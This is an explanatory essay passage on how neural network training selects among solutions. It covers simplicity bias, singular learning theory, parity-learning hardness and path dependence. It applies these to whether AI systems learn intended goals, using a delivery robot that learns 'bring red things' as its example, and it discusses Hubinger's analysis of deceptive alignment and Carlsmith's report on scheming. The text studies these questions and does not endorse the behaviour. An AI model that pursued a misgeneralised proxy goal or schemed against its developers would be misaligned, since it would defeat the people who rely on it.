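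Lempel-Ziv complexity is one choice of language among many, and it depends on the order in which one lists the 128 inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results using the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and two measures of how easily changing the input changes the output. They also tested a four-layer image network on 1,000 small photographs, measuring complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images for which a slight change would alter the network's answer. Random weights again produced simpler labellings of the images more often.

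### Training compared with random sampling

Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training picks roughly evenly from the settings that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this assumption by comparing two probabilities for each function f and training set S:

- P_SGD(f|S) is how often training on S, from random starting weights, ends at f;
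- P_B(f|S) is how often random weights give f, counting only weights that fit S perfectly.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Mingard and colleagues trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, stopped each run when the network got all of them right, and recorded its answers on 100 other images. They counted two trained networks as computing the same function if their 100 answers matched. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible lists of answers.

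Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers had to approximate P_B. They drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which gives the exact distribution of functions for an infinitely wide network and a good approximation for a wide one.

The two samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each. The two probabilities of a common function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, for pictures of clothes and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

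This is good evidence that, for these tasks, training finds functions roughly in proportion to their share of the settings. If training had mostly followed smooth routes to functions with small shares, the two lists would have been very different. But a factor of ten, though tiny compared with 30 orders of magnitude, is large compared with the gap between two short goals. When the robot's goals could refer to concepts in its world model, "bring red things" was only 8 times as probable as "bring what the customer ordered", so a deviation that Mingard and colleagues consider small could reverse that order.

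The comparison also covers only functions common enough to turn up in the samples. Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that training is as unlikely as random sampling to produce functions that make many mistakes on new images. The details of training also matter somewhat. An idealised form of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, missed functions that accounted for about a third of the ordinary training runs.

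### How strong the bias has to be

These experiments could not show that the bias is why networks generalise, because nobody had varied the bias while keeping the rest of the setup the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They again used functions of seven binary inputs and measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv complexity. Their network had ten layers of 40 units, with tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1, in place of ReLUs. When the random starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the network favoured simple functions about as strongly as a ReLU network does. Raising the standard deviation towards 8 weakened the bias and made the network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grew from layer to layer.

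They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 different random starts, and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the network with the strong bias made far fewer mistakes. When it was very complex, both networks did badly. A function picked at random from the 2^64 that fit the training half would, on average, do no better than guessing on the other half.

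The network with the weak bias still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This was not enough, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^−αK, their combined probability is proportional to

2^K · 2^−αK = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1, the functions of complexity 100 have the same total probability as those of complexity 10, although each one is individually 2^90 times less likely. With α = 0.8, their total probability is about 262,000 times that of the functions of complexity 10. The random networks behaved similarly. With a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was almost the same at every level of complexity, and with a standard deviation of 8, complex functions had nearly all of it.

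Even if each short goal is far more likely to be learned than each long one, a trained system may well learn a long goal if enough long goals fit the training data. We can conclude that the system will probably learn a short goal only if we know how strong the bias towards short goals is and how many long goals fit the data.

For the seven-input functions, the complexity of what a network learns depends largely on the training data. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit m training examples. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD learned, for several correct functions and training set sizes. As m grew, the learned functions became about as complex as the correct one. With only 64 examples, the network with the strong bias usually learned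 a function simpler than the correct one. More examples corrected this because they included inputs on which the two functions disagreed. Training the delivery robot on more red parcels would not have this effect, because its possible goals do not disagree about red parcels.

The researchers couldn't calculate such predictions for standard image datasets, but test errors on those datasets also rose when they weakened the bias. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from further biases that the training method adds.

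### Networks that favour complex functions

The tanh results suggest that the bias belongs to particular designs rather than to neural networks in general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving networks of many designs random weights, feeding them a grid of points in the plane, and treating the outputs as pixel brightness. Simple functions produce smooth images, while complex ones produce images that look like noise. They measured complexity by how rapidly brightness varies across the image (its frequency), by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

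| Part of the design | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLUs and similar units | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size | Lower |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| Number of units in each layer | None |
| Larger weights | Higher, but not with ReLUs |
| More layers | Higher, but not with ReLUs |
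| Tanh, sine and Gaussian units | Higher |
| Gating, which multiplies signals by one another | Higher, even with ReLUs |

Almost every plain ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function. Such networks can also compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, as one would expect from the number of free weights. Teney and colleagues also built a network that favoured neither low nor high frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it was practically useless.

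So common networks favour simple functions because of the parts people build them from. Teney and colleagues suggest that these parts became popular because they work well on real data, which tend to have simple patterns. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine some parts that favour simple functions with others that favour complex ones. An untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced fairly repetitive text on average over 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. Replacing its units with ReLUs made the text simpler still, while tanh or sine units made it more complex.

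The same preferences showed up after training. In one task, the network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to determine whether the remainder, when their sum was divided by M, was in the lower half of its range. ReLU networks learned this for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the answer switches more often, they fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other units learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the signals. A program for M = 4 is as short as one for M = 10, so the ReLU networks favoured low-frequency functions here rather than functions with short programs.

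Another of their tasks closely resembles the red parcels. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. In training, the correct output rose with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity, so a network could do well by using either. Teney and colleagues then tested the networks on images in which only one of the two still predicted the answer. Networks with a bias towards low complexity had learned to use the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias were best at using the digit, and those with a bias towards still higher complexity were worse at it. This supports the weaker form of the reachability hypothesis, that training more often finds the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well. It also shows that a designer can change which solution a network learns without changing the data.

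Later work treats the simplicity bias as something to measure and choose. Teney continued this research with other co-authors in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), which looks for the biases that suit real tasks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that Teney and co-authors found that a stronger preference for simplicity improves performance on image tasks, and uses a frequency-based measure to examine how the effect differs between kinds of image task. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) measures simplicity with polynomials and optimises it directly.

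### Singular learning theory

Sampling can estimate a function's share only if the function turns up often enough. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, derives a solution's share from the shape of the loss around it. The loss L is the average error per training example, where the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The theory is called singular because it covers models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

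Start with a setting of the weights where the loss is at a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose there is only one weight, w, and the loss rises by w² as w moves away from 0. The loss then stays within ε of the minimum while w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, it is flatter near the minimum, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If all d weights of a network behaved like the first example, λ would be d/2, but in a neural network it is smaller. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a small λ means that more of the nearby settings have a similarly low loss.

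Now suppose we choose the weights by Bayesian inference, starting from a roughly even distribution over settings. After n examples, each setting has a weight in the distribution proportional to e^(−nL). A setting whose loss is 1/n above the minimum loses only a factor of e, while settings with much higher losses hardly count. The settings that matter are therefore those within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, or n^−λ. The total weight of the solution is about

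e^(−nL) · n^−λ

The free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of this total:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

A solution with a lower F has a higher probability. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises complexity. A solution with a larger λ needs its weights to be set more precisely, so fewer settings work. The second term corresponds to the k bits that a goal fixed in the 20-bit network, except that the precision now depends on the amount of data. With about a million examples (2^20), each unit of λ adds 20 bits to F, so a weight with λ = 1/2 adds 10.

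For example, suppose the simpler of two solutions to the same task has a loss that is 0.001 higher and a λ that is 50 lower. Its higher loss adds 0.001n to its free energy, and its lower λ subtracts 50 ln n.

| Examples (n) | Cost of the higher loss (0.001n) | Saving from the lower λ (50 ln n) | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | Simpler |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simpler |
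| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | More complex |

The switch is abrupt, because the odds between the solutions are e to the power of the difference in F. At 660,000 examples the simpler solution is ahead by about 22,000 to 1, and at 680,000 the more complex one is ahead by about 5,000 to 1. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the crossing point somewhat.)

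If two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and the solution with the lower λ is always favoured. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as the way Bayesian inference chooses between algorithms that perform equally well. Under the simplicity prior, more red parcels left the odds between the delivery robot's three goals unchanged. Here, each additional red parcel makes the simpler goal more likely, because the weights that the longer goal needs must be set more precisely. If the λ of "bring parcels" is 1 higher than that of "bring red things", the odds in favour of red things are about 1,000 to 1 after 1,000 parcels and 10,000 to 1 after 10,000.

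But all of this describes Bayesian inference with a lot of data. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the theory also assumes the examples are independent draws from one distribution. A robot whose actions determine what it sees next would violate this assumption. More importantly, gradient descent does not sample from the Bayesian distribution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The experiments with handwritten digits suggest that it might, at least roughly, for networks of that size. Researchers are also applying the theory to particular episodes in training, such as grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking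 via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026).

### Testing λ against compression

If λ measures complexity, networks with a lower λ should be easier to compress. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this and an experimental test.

The mathematics concerns a two-part message, in which a sender describes a network and then sends the data in a code that is efficient if the network predicts them well. The sender and receiver both know the architecture, so they can agree to give short codewords to functions that take up a large volume of weight settings. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, when the architecture can represent the true source of the data exactly, such a code needs only about λ log₂ n more bits than the best possible code. So λ is a description length in a language that the architecture supplies. The architecture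 is fixed before training, so this measure avoids Carlsmith's trivial simplicity.

The experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. The researchers rounded each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values for which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A model that tolerates coarser rounding is more compressible. The theory predicts that the number of bits needed per weight rises in proportion to λ, and over a large part of training the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Models with a higher λ also tended to be harder to compress by other methods.

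This is the most direct evidence that λ tracks description length in large networks, but it has weaknesses. The fit omits some training checkpoints. Both λ and the number of values needed rise during training, so we would expect some correlation even if they were barely related, though not necessarily such a straight line. Urdshals and colleagues also say that their estimates of λ depend on the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

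λ rises during training, so a network can become more complex as it learns despite a preference for simplicity. This happens when the improvement in loss outweighs the added complexity, as in the case with a million examples. The trend may look different by another measure. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure from algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity, and reports movement towards simplicity in networks whose weights can take only two values.

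### From functions to goals

None of these researchers measured the length of a goal. The experiments on functions come closest to measuring the complexity of a policy. But a short goal such as checkmate can require a complicated policy, and a very simple policy such as always turning left hardly amounts to a goal. A bias towards simple policies could therefore work against systems that pursue any goal. It would favour short goals only among systems that were about as complex as each other in their planning and knowledge of the world.

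The 2020 method of counting functions also can't distinguish goals that agree on the test examples, such as "bring red things" and "bring parcels" when every test image shows a red parcel. Distinguishing them would require test examples like the blue parcel and the red bucket. One could then compare how often training produces each goal with that goal's share of the settings. The experiment with coloured digits used this kind of test, but its networks only produced numbers and had no outcome to steer towards.

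The estimates of λ for Pythia describe whole language models, and a goal would be a very small part of one. The 13-bit difference between "bring red things" and "bring what the customer ordered" corresponds to a difference in λ of about 0.65 at a million examples. An estimate for a model with billions of weights is unlikely to detect such a small difference. Two small networks that learned different goals from the same data would be easier to compare.

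## Can a goal be short to describe and still hard for gradient descent to find?

A rule can take few bits to specify and still be practically impossible for gradient descent to learn. The standard example is parity. Suppose we secretly pick 10 positions in a 100-bit string, then label random strings by whether they have an odd or even number of ones in those positions. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to pick the positions, so about 44 bits are enough to specify the rule.

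A linear rule counts each 1 in the input as +1 and each 0 as −1, multiplies each by a weight for its position, and answers yes if the total is positive. With 100 weights of eight bits each, the rule takes about 800 bits to describe. Networks learn linear rules easily, but ordinary training makes no visible progress on the parity, even though the simplicity prior would make the parity 2^756 times as probable as any particular linear rule.

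An approximate version of the linear rule can take fewer than 800 bits, but even keeping only the sign of each weight takes 100 bits, more than twice as many as the parity needs. If the weights cover their range evenly, this sign-only version gives the same answer as the full rule on about five strings in six.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

The examples contain plenty of information. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is below 1 in 60,000. A program also doesn't have to try the candidates one by one. Parity is addition with 1 + 1 = 0, so each example is an equation in 100 unknowns, and the school method of eliminating unknowns solves them quickly.

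Gradient descent needs small changes that improve the score, and there are none when the rule is parity. A guess with nine of the ten positions right still disagrees with the true rule on half of all strings, so it scores no better than a guess with none right.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah calculated how much the gradient would change if the labels came from a different parity function. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error as the loss, the true rule h affects the gradient for a given weight only through the average of h(x)·g(x) over all strings x, where g(x) is how fast the network's output on x changes with that weight.

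This average is the component of g in the direction of h. The product of two different parities averages zero, which makes them perpendicular in the same sense as the axes of a graph. The squares of g's components along perpendicular axes add up to at most the squared length of g. With 1.7 × 10^13 axes, the average squared component is at most the squared length divided by 1.7 × 10^13. Adding this up over all the weights gives

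Var ≤ G² / |H|

Here Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one rule and the mean gradient for all the rules. G² is a bound on the average squared sensitivity of the network's output to its weights, and |H| is the number of rules. For the ten-bit parities, the part of the gradient that depends on the rule is typically no more than G divided by four million. A gradient estimated from m random examples has an error of roughly G/√m, so detecting that part would take more than ten trillion examples per step. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help in itself.

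Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities of increasing length. The networks were large enough to represent all of these parities, but at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The result belongs to the theory of statistical queries, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In a statistical-query algorithm, each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, with a small error. The algorithm has no access to single examples. The gradient of the average loss is one such average. Kearns proved that any algorithm of this kind needs exponentially many queries to learn some parities.

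A linear rule gives a much stronger signal. If all 100 weights are equal, the rule is a majority vote, and each bit agrees with the result about 54% of the time, a correlation of about 0.08. A few thousand examples are enough to detect this correlation for every bit, and each weight can move in the right direction before the others are correct.

### One rule from different starting weights

Gradient descent does learn smaller parities. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in every setting reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps, although a few networks needed larger batches. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early,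 so gradient descent was not finding the solution by random search.

Barak and colleagues explain the hidden progress with a single ReLU whose weights all start at 1. Each weight's gradient depends on how well a majority vote of all n bits correlates with the product of the parity and that weight's own bit. If the bit is one of the k secret ones, the multiplication cancels it and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The majority vote correlates slightly better with the smaller parity, so the weights on the secret bits get slightly larger gradients. The gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting a gap of size γ takes about 1/γ² examples, so the number of examples grows as n^(k−1). With 100 bits, this scaling gives 10,000 examples for three secret bits and 10^18 for ten, though factors that depend on k considerably reduce the second figure.

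The gradient contains the information needed to identify a parity, but in digits too small for training to use. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that one gradient of a single neuron can identify any parity of a given size if the gradient is precise enough.

The parity of all 100 bits is also hard to learn, so the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation. This rule has no secret positions, and a program for it takes one short line. Statistical-query bounds don't cover it, since an algorithm could output this one rule without looking at the data. But in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that a standard noisy form of gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to learn it, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and normally distributed starting weights. Because of its constants,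 the proof applies only to parities of many hundreds of bits, but they note that standard methods already fail in practice at moderate lengths.

The starting weights can determine whether a network learns the full parity. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing them for a network with one hidden layer. If the hidden weights start at +1 or −1 at random, the network learns the full parity perfectly in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the string. If they come from a normal distribution, the network does no better than guessing after that many steps.

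The reason is that each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. When the weights are all +1 or −1, the sum depends only on the number of positions where the string and the weights differ. Whether this number is odd or even determines the parity of the string, up to a sign set by the weights. The output layer then only has to map these sums to the parity. With weights such as 0.3 and −1.7, the sum also depends on which positions differ.

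Abbe and colleagues connect the failure to gradient alignment, their term for the average squared difference, at the start of training, between the gradient for the true labels and the gradient for coin-flip labels. They prove, under some conditions, that a network won't learn in a reasonable time if this difference is exponentially small. The rule and the architecture are the same in both cases, so description length in any fixed language can't explain why only one succeeds.

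### Intermediate steps

A longer rule can even be the easier one. When the inputs are +1 and −1, the product of several inputs is their parity. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ with the sum

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The sum is called a staircase. Its first term depends on a single input, which gives a clear gradient. Once the network uses z₁, the second term adds only one unknown input, and each later term adds one more. To learn the product alone, the network has to find all four inputs at once.

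A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are in the best possible order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the bare product a leap of 4. With d inputs and a leap of L, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1. Applied to the ten secret bits out of 100, with constant factors left out, the formula gives:

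| Function | Bits to specify | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the 10 inputs | 44 | 10 | 10^18 |
| The same plus the parity of 5 of them | 52 | 5 | 10^8 |
| Full staircase of 10 terms | 66 | 1 | 100 |

The second function needs 8 more bits to specify which five inputs form the extra term, and the staircase needs 22 more bits than the parity to specify an order for its inputs. Each addition makes the function longer to describe but much easier to learn. The conjecture has been proved only for a class of functions of normally distributed inputs and for two-layer networks with some restrictions on training. It also matched an experiment with 100 inputs and terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, in which the network learned the terms one after another, with long plateaus between them.

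Training can also supply the steps directly. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks saw several pictures, each of a sloping line, and had to give the parity of the slopes. Networks that also received a label for each slope learned much faster. When each example contained enough pictures, networks that received only the parity label made no progress, even with eight times as many training steps.

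Written-out reasoning works similarly. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split a parity into a tree of two-bit parities, so that eight secret bits require seven small calculations. Each is easier to find because there are only 4,950 ways to choose two bits out of 100, compared with 1.9 × 10^11 ways to choose eight. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate results. Training on final answers alone fails in any polynomial number of steps if the gradients contain tiny, unfavourable errors and the number of secret bits grows in proportion to the length of the string. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where revealing one bit turns a three-bit parity into an easier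 two-bit one.

Natural tasks often give partial credit without anyone designing them to. Parity is hard partly because the input bits are uniformly random. If each bit were zero 90% of the time, each secret bit would have a correlation of about 0.08 with the label, as strong as in the majority vote. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a favourable distribution. A delivery robot in a mixed warehouse would also get partial credit, since reading just the first letter of each label improves its deliveries. "Bring what the customer ordered" could then be easy to learn despite its long description. But if every parcel is red and ordered, reading the first letter doesn't improve deliveries.

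The difficulty of learning parity also depends on using an ordinary network. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, if the network and its starting weights are specially designed. Training then carries out the steps of that algorithm, such as eliminating unknowns, and the same design works whichever of these functions the network has to learn. The design fails when training averages over large enough batches and the gradients contain some noise. There is no obvious practical reason to build such a network, but its existence rules out any general claim that gradient training can't learn parity.

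### Features that are easy to extract

When several features predict the training labels equally well, networks tend to rely on the one they can most easily extract and use. A very small model shows how this can happen.

Suppose the robot's score for an object is w₁ times its colour signal plus w₂ times its label signal. Every parcel in training is red and was ordered by a customer, with a colour signal of 2, a label signal of 1 and a correct score of 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its signal, so every step changes w₁ twice as much as w₂, and gradient descent starting from (0, 0) ends at (2, 1). In the new warehouse, a red bucket that nobody ordered scores 4 and a blue parcel that a customer ordered scores 1, so the robot ranks the bucket higher.

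Swapping the strengths of the two signals would reverse this preference without changing the description of either goal, and so would different starting weights. If the weights start at (−2, 4), training ends at (0, 5), and the robot ignores colour. In both cases, training ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. This is a general property of gradient descent with squared error in linear models, although larger networks also change their features as they learn.

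A signal can be strong because the input makes it obvious, as with colour in a photograph, or because earlier training has already built it. A network that had learned to read order numbers from scanned documents would begin with a strong label signal. Description length conditional on the starting network can partly account for the effect of earlier training, much as language B made the customer's order short to state. But it doesn't fully explain which goals are hard to find, since the full parity has a short description whatever network we start from.

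Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on frequency, the number of weights needed, the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, Kolmogorov complexity, and how easily one can read the feature from an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. This is plausible for natural data but not guaranteed, because the measures rank the parity and the linear rule differently, and both are ordinary mathematical functions.

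In Paren's experiments, each feature is the parity of an unknown half of d bits, and a larger d makes the feature less available. Within this family, description length and difficulty rise together. Small transformers coped better with noisy labels than multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of fully connected layers. But the transformers struggled with long parities even with a lot of data, while the perceptrons kept improving with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

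### Short programs or nearby ones

Commenters on an alignment forum have debated whether description length influences gradient descent at every step. One argued that it does, because simple behaviours fill more of the space of weights and training should therefore favour them even before the network has learned anything useful. Another asked what the short description of GPT-3's 175 billion weights was. The first replied that "short" was relative and could mean 500 gigabytes, since the claim was that the selected behaviour is simple compared with others the same process could have selected.

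The second commenter thought that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (roughly, small weights) rather than a short description. Their counterexample was a model consisting of a single square matrix. Its behaviour generally has no description shorter than the matrix itself. Matrices that map some direction to zero behave more simply, but a random matrix almost never does this, so the pressure towards them is negligible.

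The counterexample works for a model in which every setting of the weights gives a different function. The experiments with random weights showed that ordinary networks are not like this. But the relative version of the claim is much weaker than it sounds, because if training only selects among behaviours near the current weights, a shorter goal further away is no more likely to be learned because it is short. The ten-bit parity is an example, since no sequence of small improvements leads to it.

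### Path dependence

If training compares only nearby behaviours, its result could depend on what the network learns first. Path dependence is how much the result depends on this early learning, beyond the effects of the data and the inductive bias. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes two extremes. When path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different systems, so predicting the result requires knowing which features the network learns first and how much each step improves the score. When it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution regardless of what they learn early on.

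Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes a study that repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalised in the same way and others completely differently. He also cites reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes learns the task and sometimes learns almost nothing. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking and the match between training and random sampling. He says he would "lean a little bit towards low path dependence" but considers both possible, along with anything in between.

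The BERT result is weaker evidence of path dependence than it looks, because random sampling also gives different results from one draw to the next. If "bring red things" has eight times the share of "bring what the customer ordered", a process with no path dependence would still produce the second goal in one run out of nine. Showing path dependence would require finding something early in a run, such as the first feature the network uses, that predicts the outcome better than the overall shares do. The failed reinforcement learning runs are a separate case, because they didn't find any solution that fits.

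Grokking networks eventually settle on an exact algorithm, and researchers have worked it out for one of them, a transformer trained on modular addition. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) describes its solution as organised around Fourier structure, meaning it represents numbers with waves. But in these tasks only one rule gives the right answers on new problems, so they don't test what happens when several rules fit equally well, as with the robot's goals.

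In the parity experiments, Barak and colleagues found that how long a network took to learn depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on the order of the examples, but all the successful runs learned the same parity. When training time is limited, however, the speed of learning can also determine the result. Paren found that giving transformers more distinct examples for the same number of steps could slow learning so much that their final accuracy fell. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when training time increased with the amount of data. If two goals fit the data and the robot develops one much sooner, it may have little error left from which to learn the other.

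### Which measures predict reachability

Volume, the share of weight settings that produce a function, predicts better than description length how hard the ten-bit parity is for gradient descent to find. Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a random network correlating substantially with a sparse parity falls exponentially as the number of input bits grows. Parities are short to describe but rare, which the upper bound on the probability of complex functions allows.

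But volume can overestimate or underestimate how hard a function is for gradient descent to find. It makes a three-bit parity look far harder than it is, because gradient descent uses the small gap in the gradients and doesn't have to find the parity by chance. It can also make a parity look too easy. Given enough examples to rule out every other function, random sampling restricted to perfect fits would always return the ten-bit parity, while gradient descent would still have no useful signal.

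The gradient signal explains both cases and also separates the two sets of starting weights for the full parity. However, one has to measure it throughout training, not only at the start, because the later terms of a staircase become easy to learn only after the network has learned the earlier ones. Doing so makes the signal more accurate than volume but harder to use as a forecast. Distance from the starting weights gives the exact answer in the two-weight robot and is a useful guide when training changes a network only slightly, as in brief fine-tuning.

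All these measures tend to agree with description length when a short rule competes with a table of memorised answers, or a smooth function with a jagged one. They also agree when the network already has the concepts a goal needs and each part of the goal improves the score by itself. For "bring red things" and "bring what the customer ordered", the strength of the colour and label signals in the starting network is probably a better guide than the 13-bit difference in length.

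## Are human values a harder target than simpler goals?

In the debate that followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some people used description length to argue that training will make AI systems competent before it makes them good. A general method for acting competently takes only a few lines to state: search the possible actions, find the one with the highest expected score, and take it. Human values consist of many drives that often conflict, and few people could write theirs down in a handful of pages. If things with longer descriptions take more work to train into a system, training should produce the general method long before it produces human values.

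The premise that human values are complex is older than this argument and is usually called "complexity of value". *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing from 2007 for the idea that acting on human values may take many particular rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. Training might easily give a system complicated values of some kind, but giving it one particular complicated set is difficult. People who make the argument think the same difficulty arises for obedience or any other trait worth aiming for.

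### Counting knowledge on both sides

The few lines describe an ideal that no computer can run. A chess program that searches every possible game to its end would fit on a page, but it would never finish choosing its first move. Human brains and language models only approximate the ideal, and they are enormous. Defenders of the argument accept this, but they think the underlying method is simple and the size comes from implementing it.

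Much of the description length of human values is information about people, such as what they enjoy, what they resent and which promises they think they may break. A capable system needs most of that information whatever its goal is, so we should treat it the same way when measuring values and competence. If we count knowledge of the world, competence has a very long description too. If we take that knowledge as given, as conditional complexity does, the description of values becomes much shorter. Values look far longer than competence only if we count the knowledge for values but not for competence.

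Length alone doesn't make a target impossible to learn. Suppose a full statement of someone's values filled 1,000 pages of 3,000 characters each. At eight bits per character, that is 24 million bits, which would easily fit in a network with a billion weights.

Critics also argue that most directions in which one can point a gun miss the target, but that this is little evidence of whether someone who aims at it will hit it. Defenders reply that if the target is beyond the Moon and the weapon is a musket, we can be confident of a miss. They see two ways for developers to hit the target of human values. Developers could write those values out in full, which philosophers have failed to do, or train a system to work out what people value and act on it. Defenders think developers have no training signal that would reliably produce such a system, because human behaviour reflects people's values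 only in a confused way.

This reply is more convincing than the original argument, but it concerns the training signal rather than description length. On almost every task, even a small gain in competence improves the score, so gradient descent can build competence gradually. But a system that wants to do what its raters value and a system that wants their approval will often give the same answers. When they do, they get the same score, so training can't favour the first system, just as more examples with red parcels can't favour "bring what the customer ordered".

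### The price of a pointer

If a capable system already represents what people value, making it value those things too may add little to its description length. In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of the increase.

The first concerns how many parameters it takes to represent a concept at all. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of its capacity to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them. (He mentions that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words.) Dividing 10 billion parameters by 10,000 concepts gives a million parameters for each. Even if a rival goal took only one parameter, using it instead of honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

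Both inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. With 10% of the capacity and only 1,000 concepts, honesty would take 100 million parameters, which is still only a ten-thousandth of the model. A more serious problem is that the division assumes each concept has its own parameters. Honesty, promising and evidence probably share many. Representing honesty could then involve far more than a million parameters, while adding it to a model that already had the related concepts would take far fewer.

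Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative but mostly irrelevant, because any capable model will represent honesty whether or not it values it. He thinks the relevant quantity is the extra description length needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, the description of a goal that amounts to "go for that" may be no longer for wabi-sabi than for pleasure.

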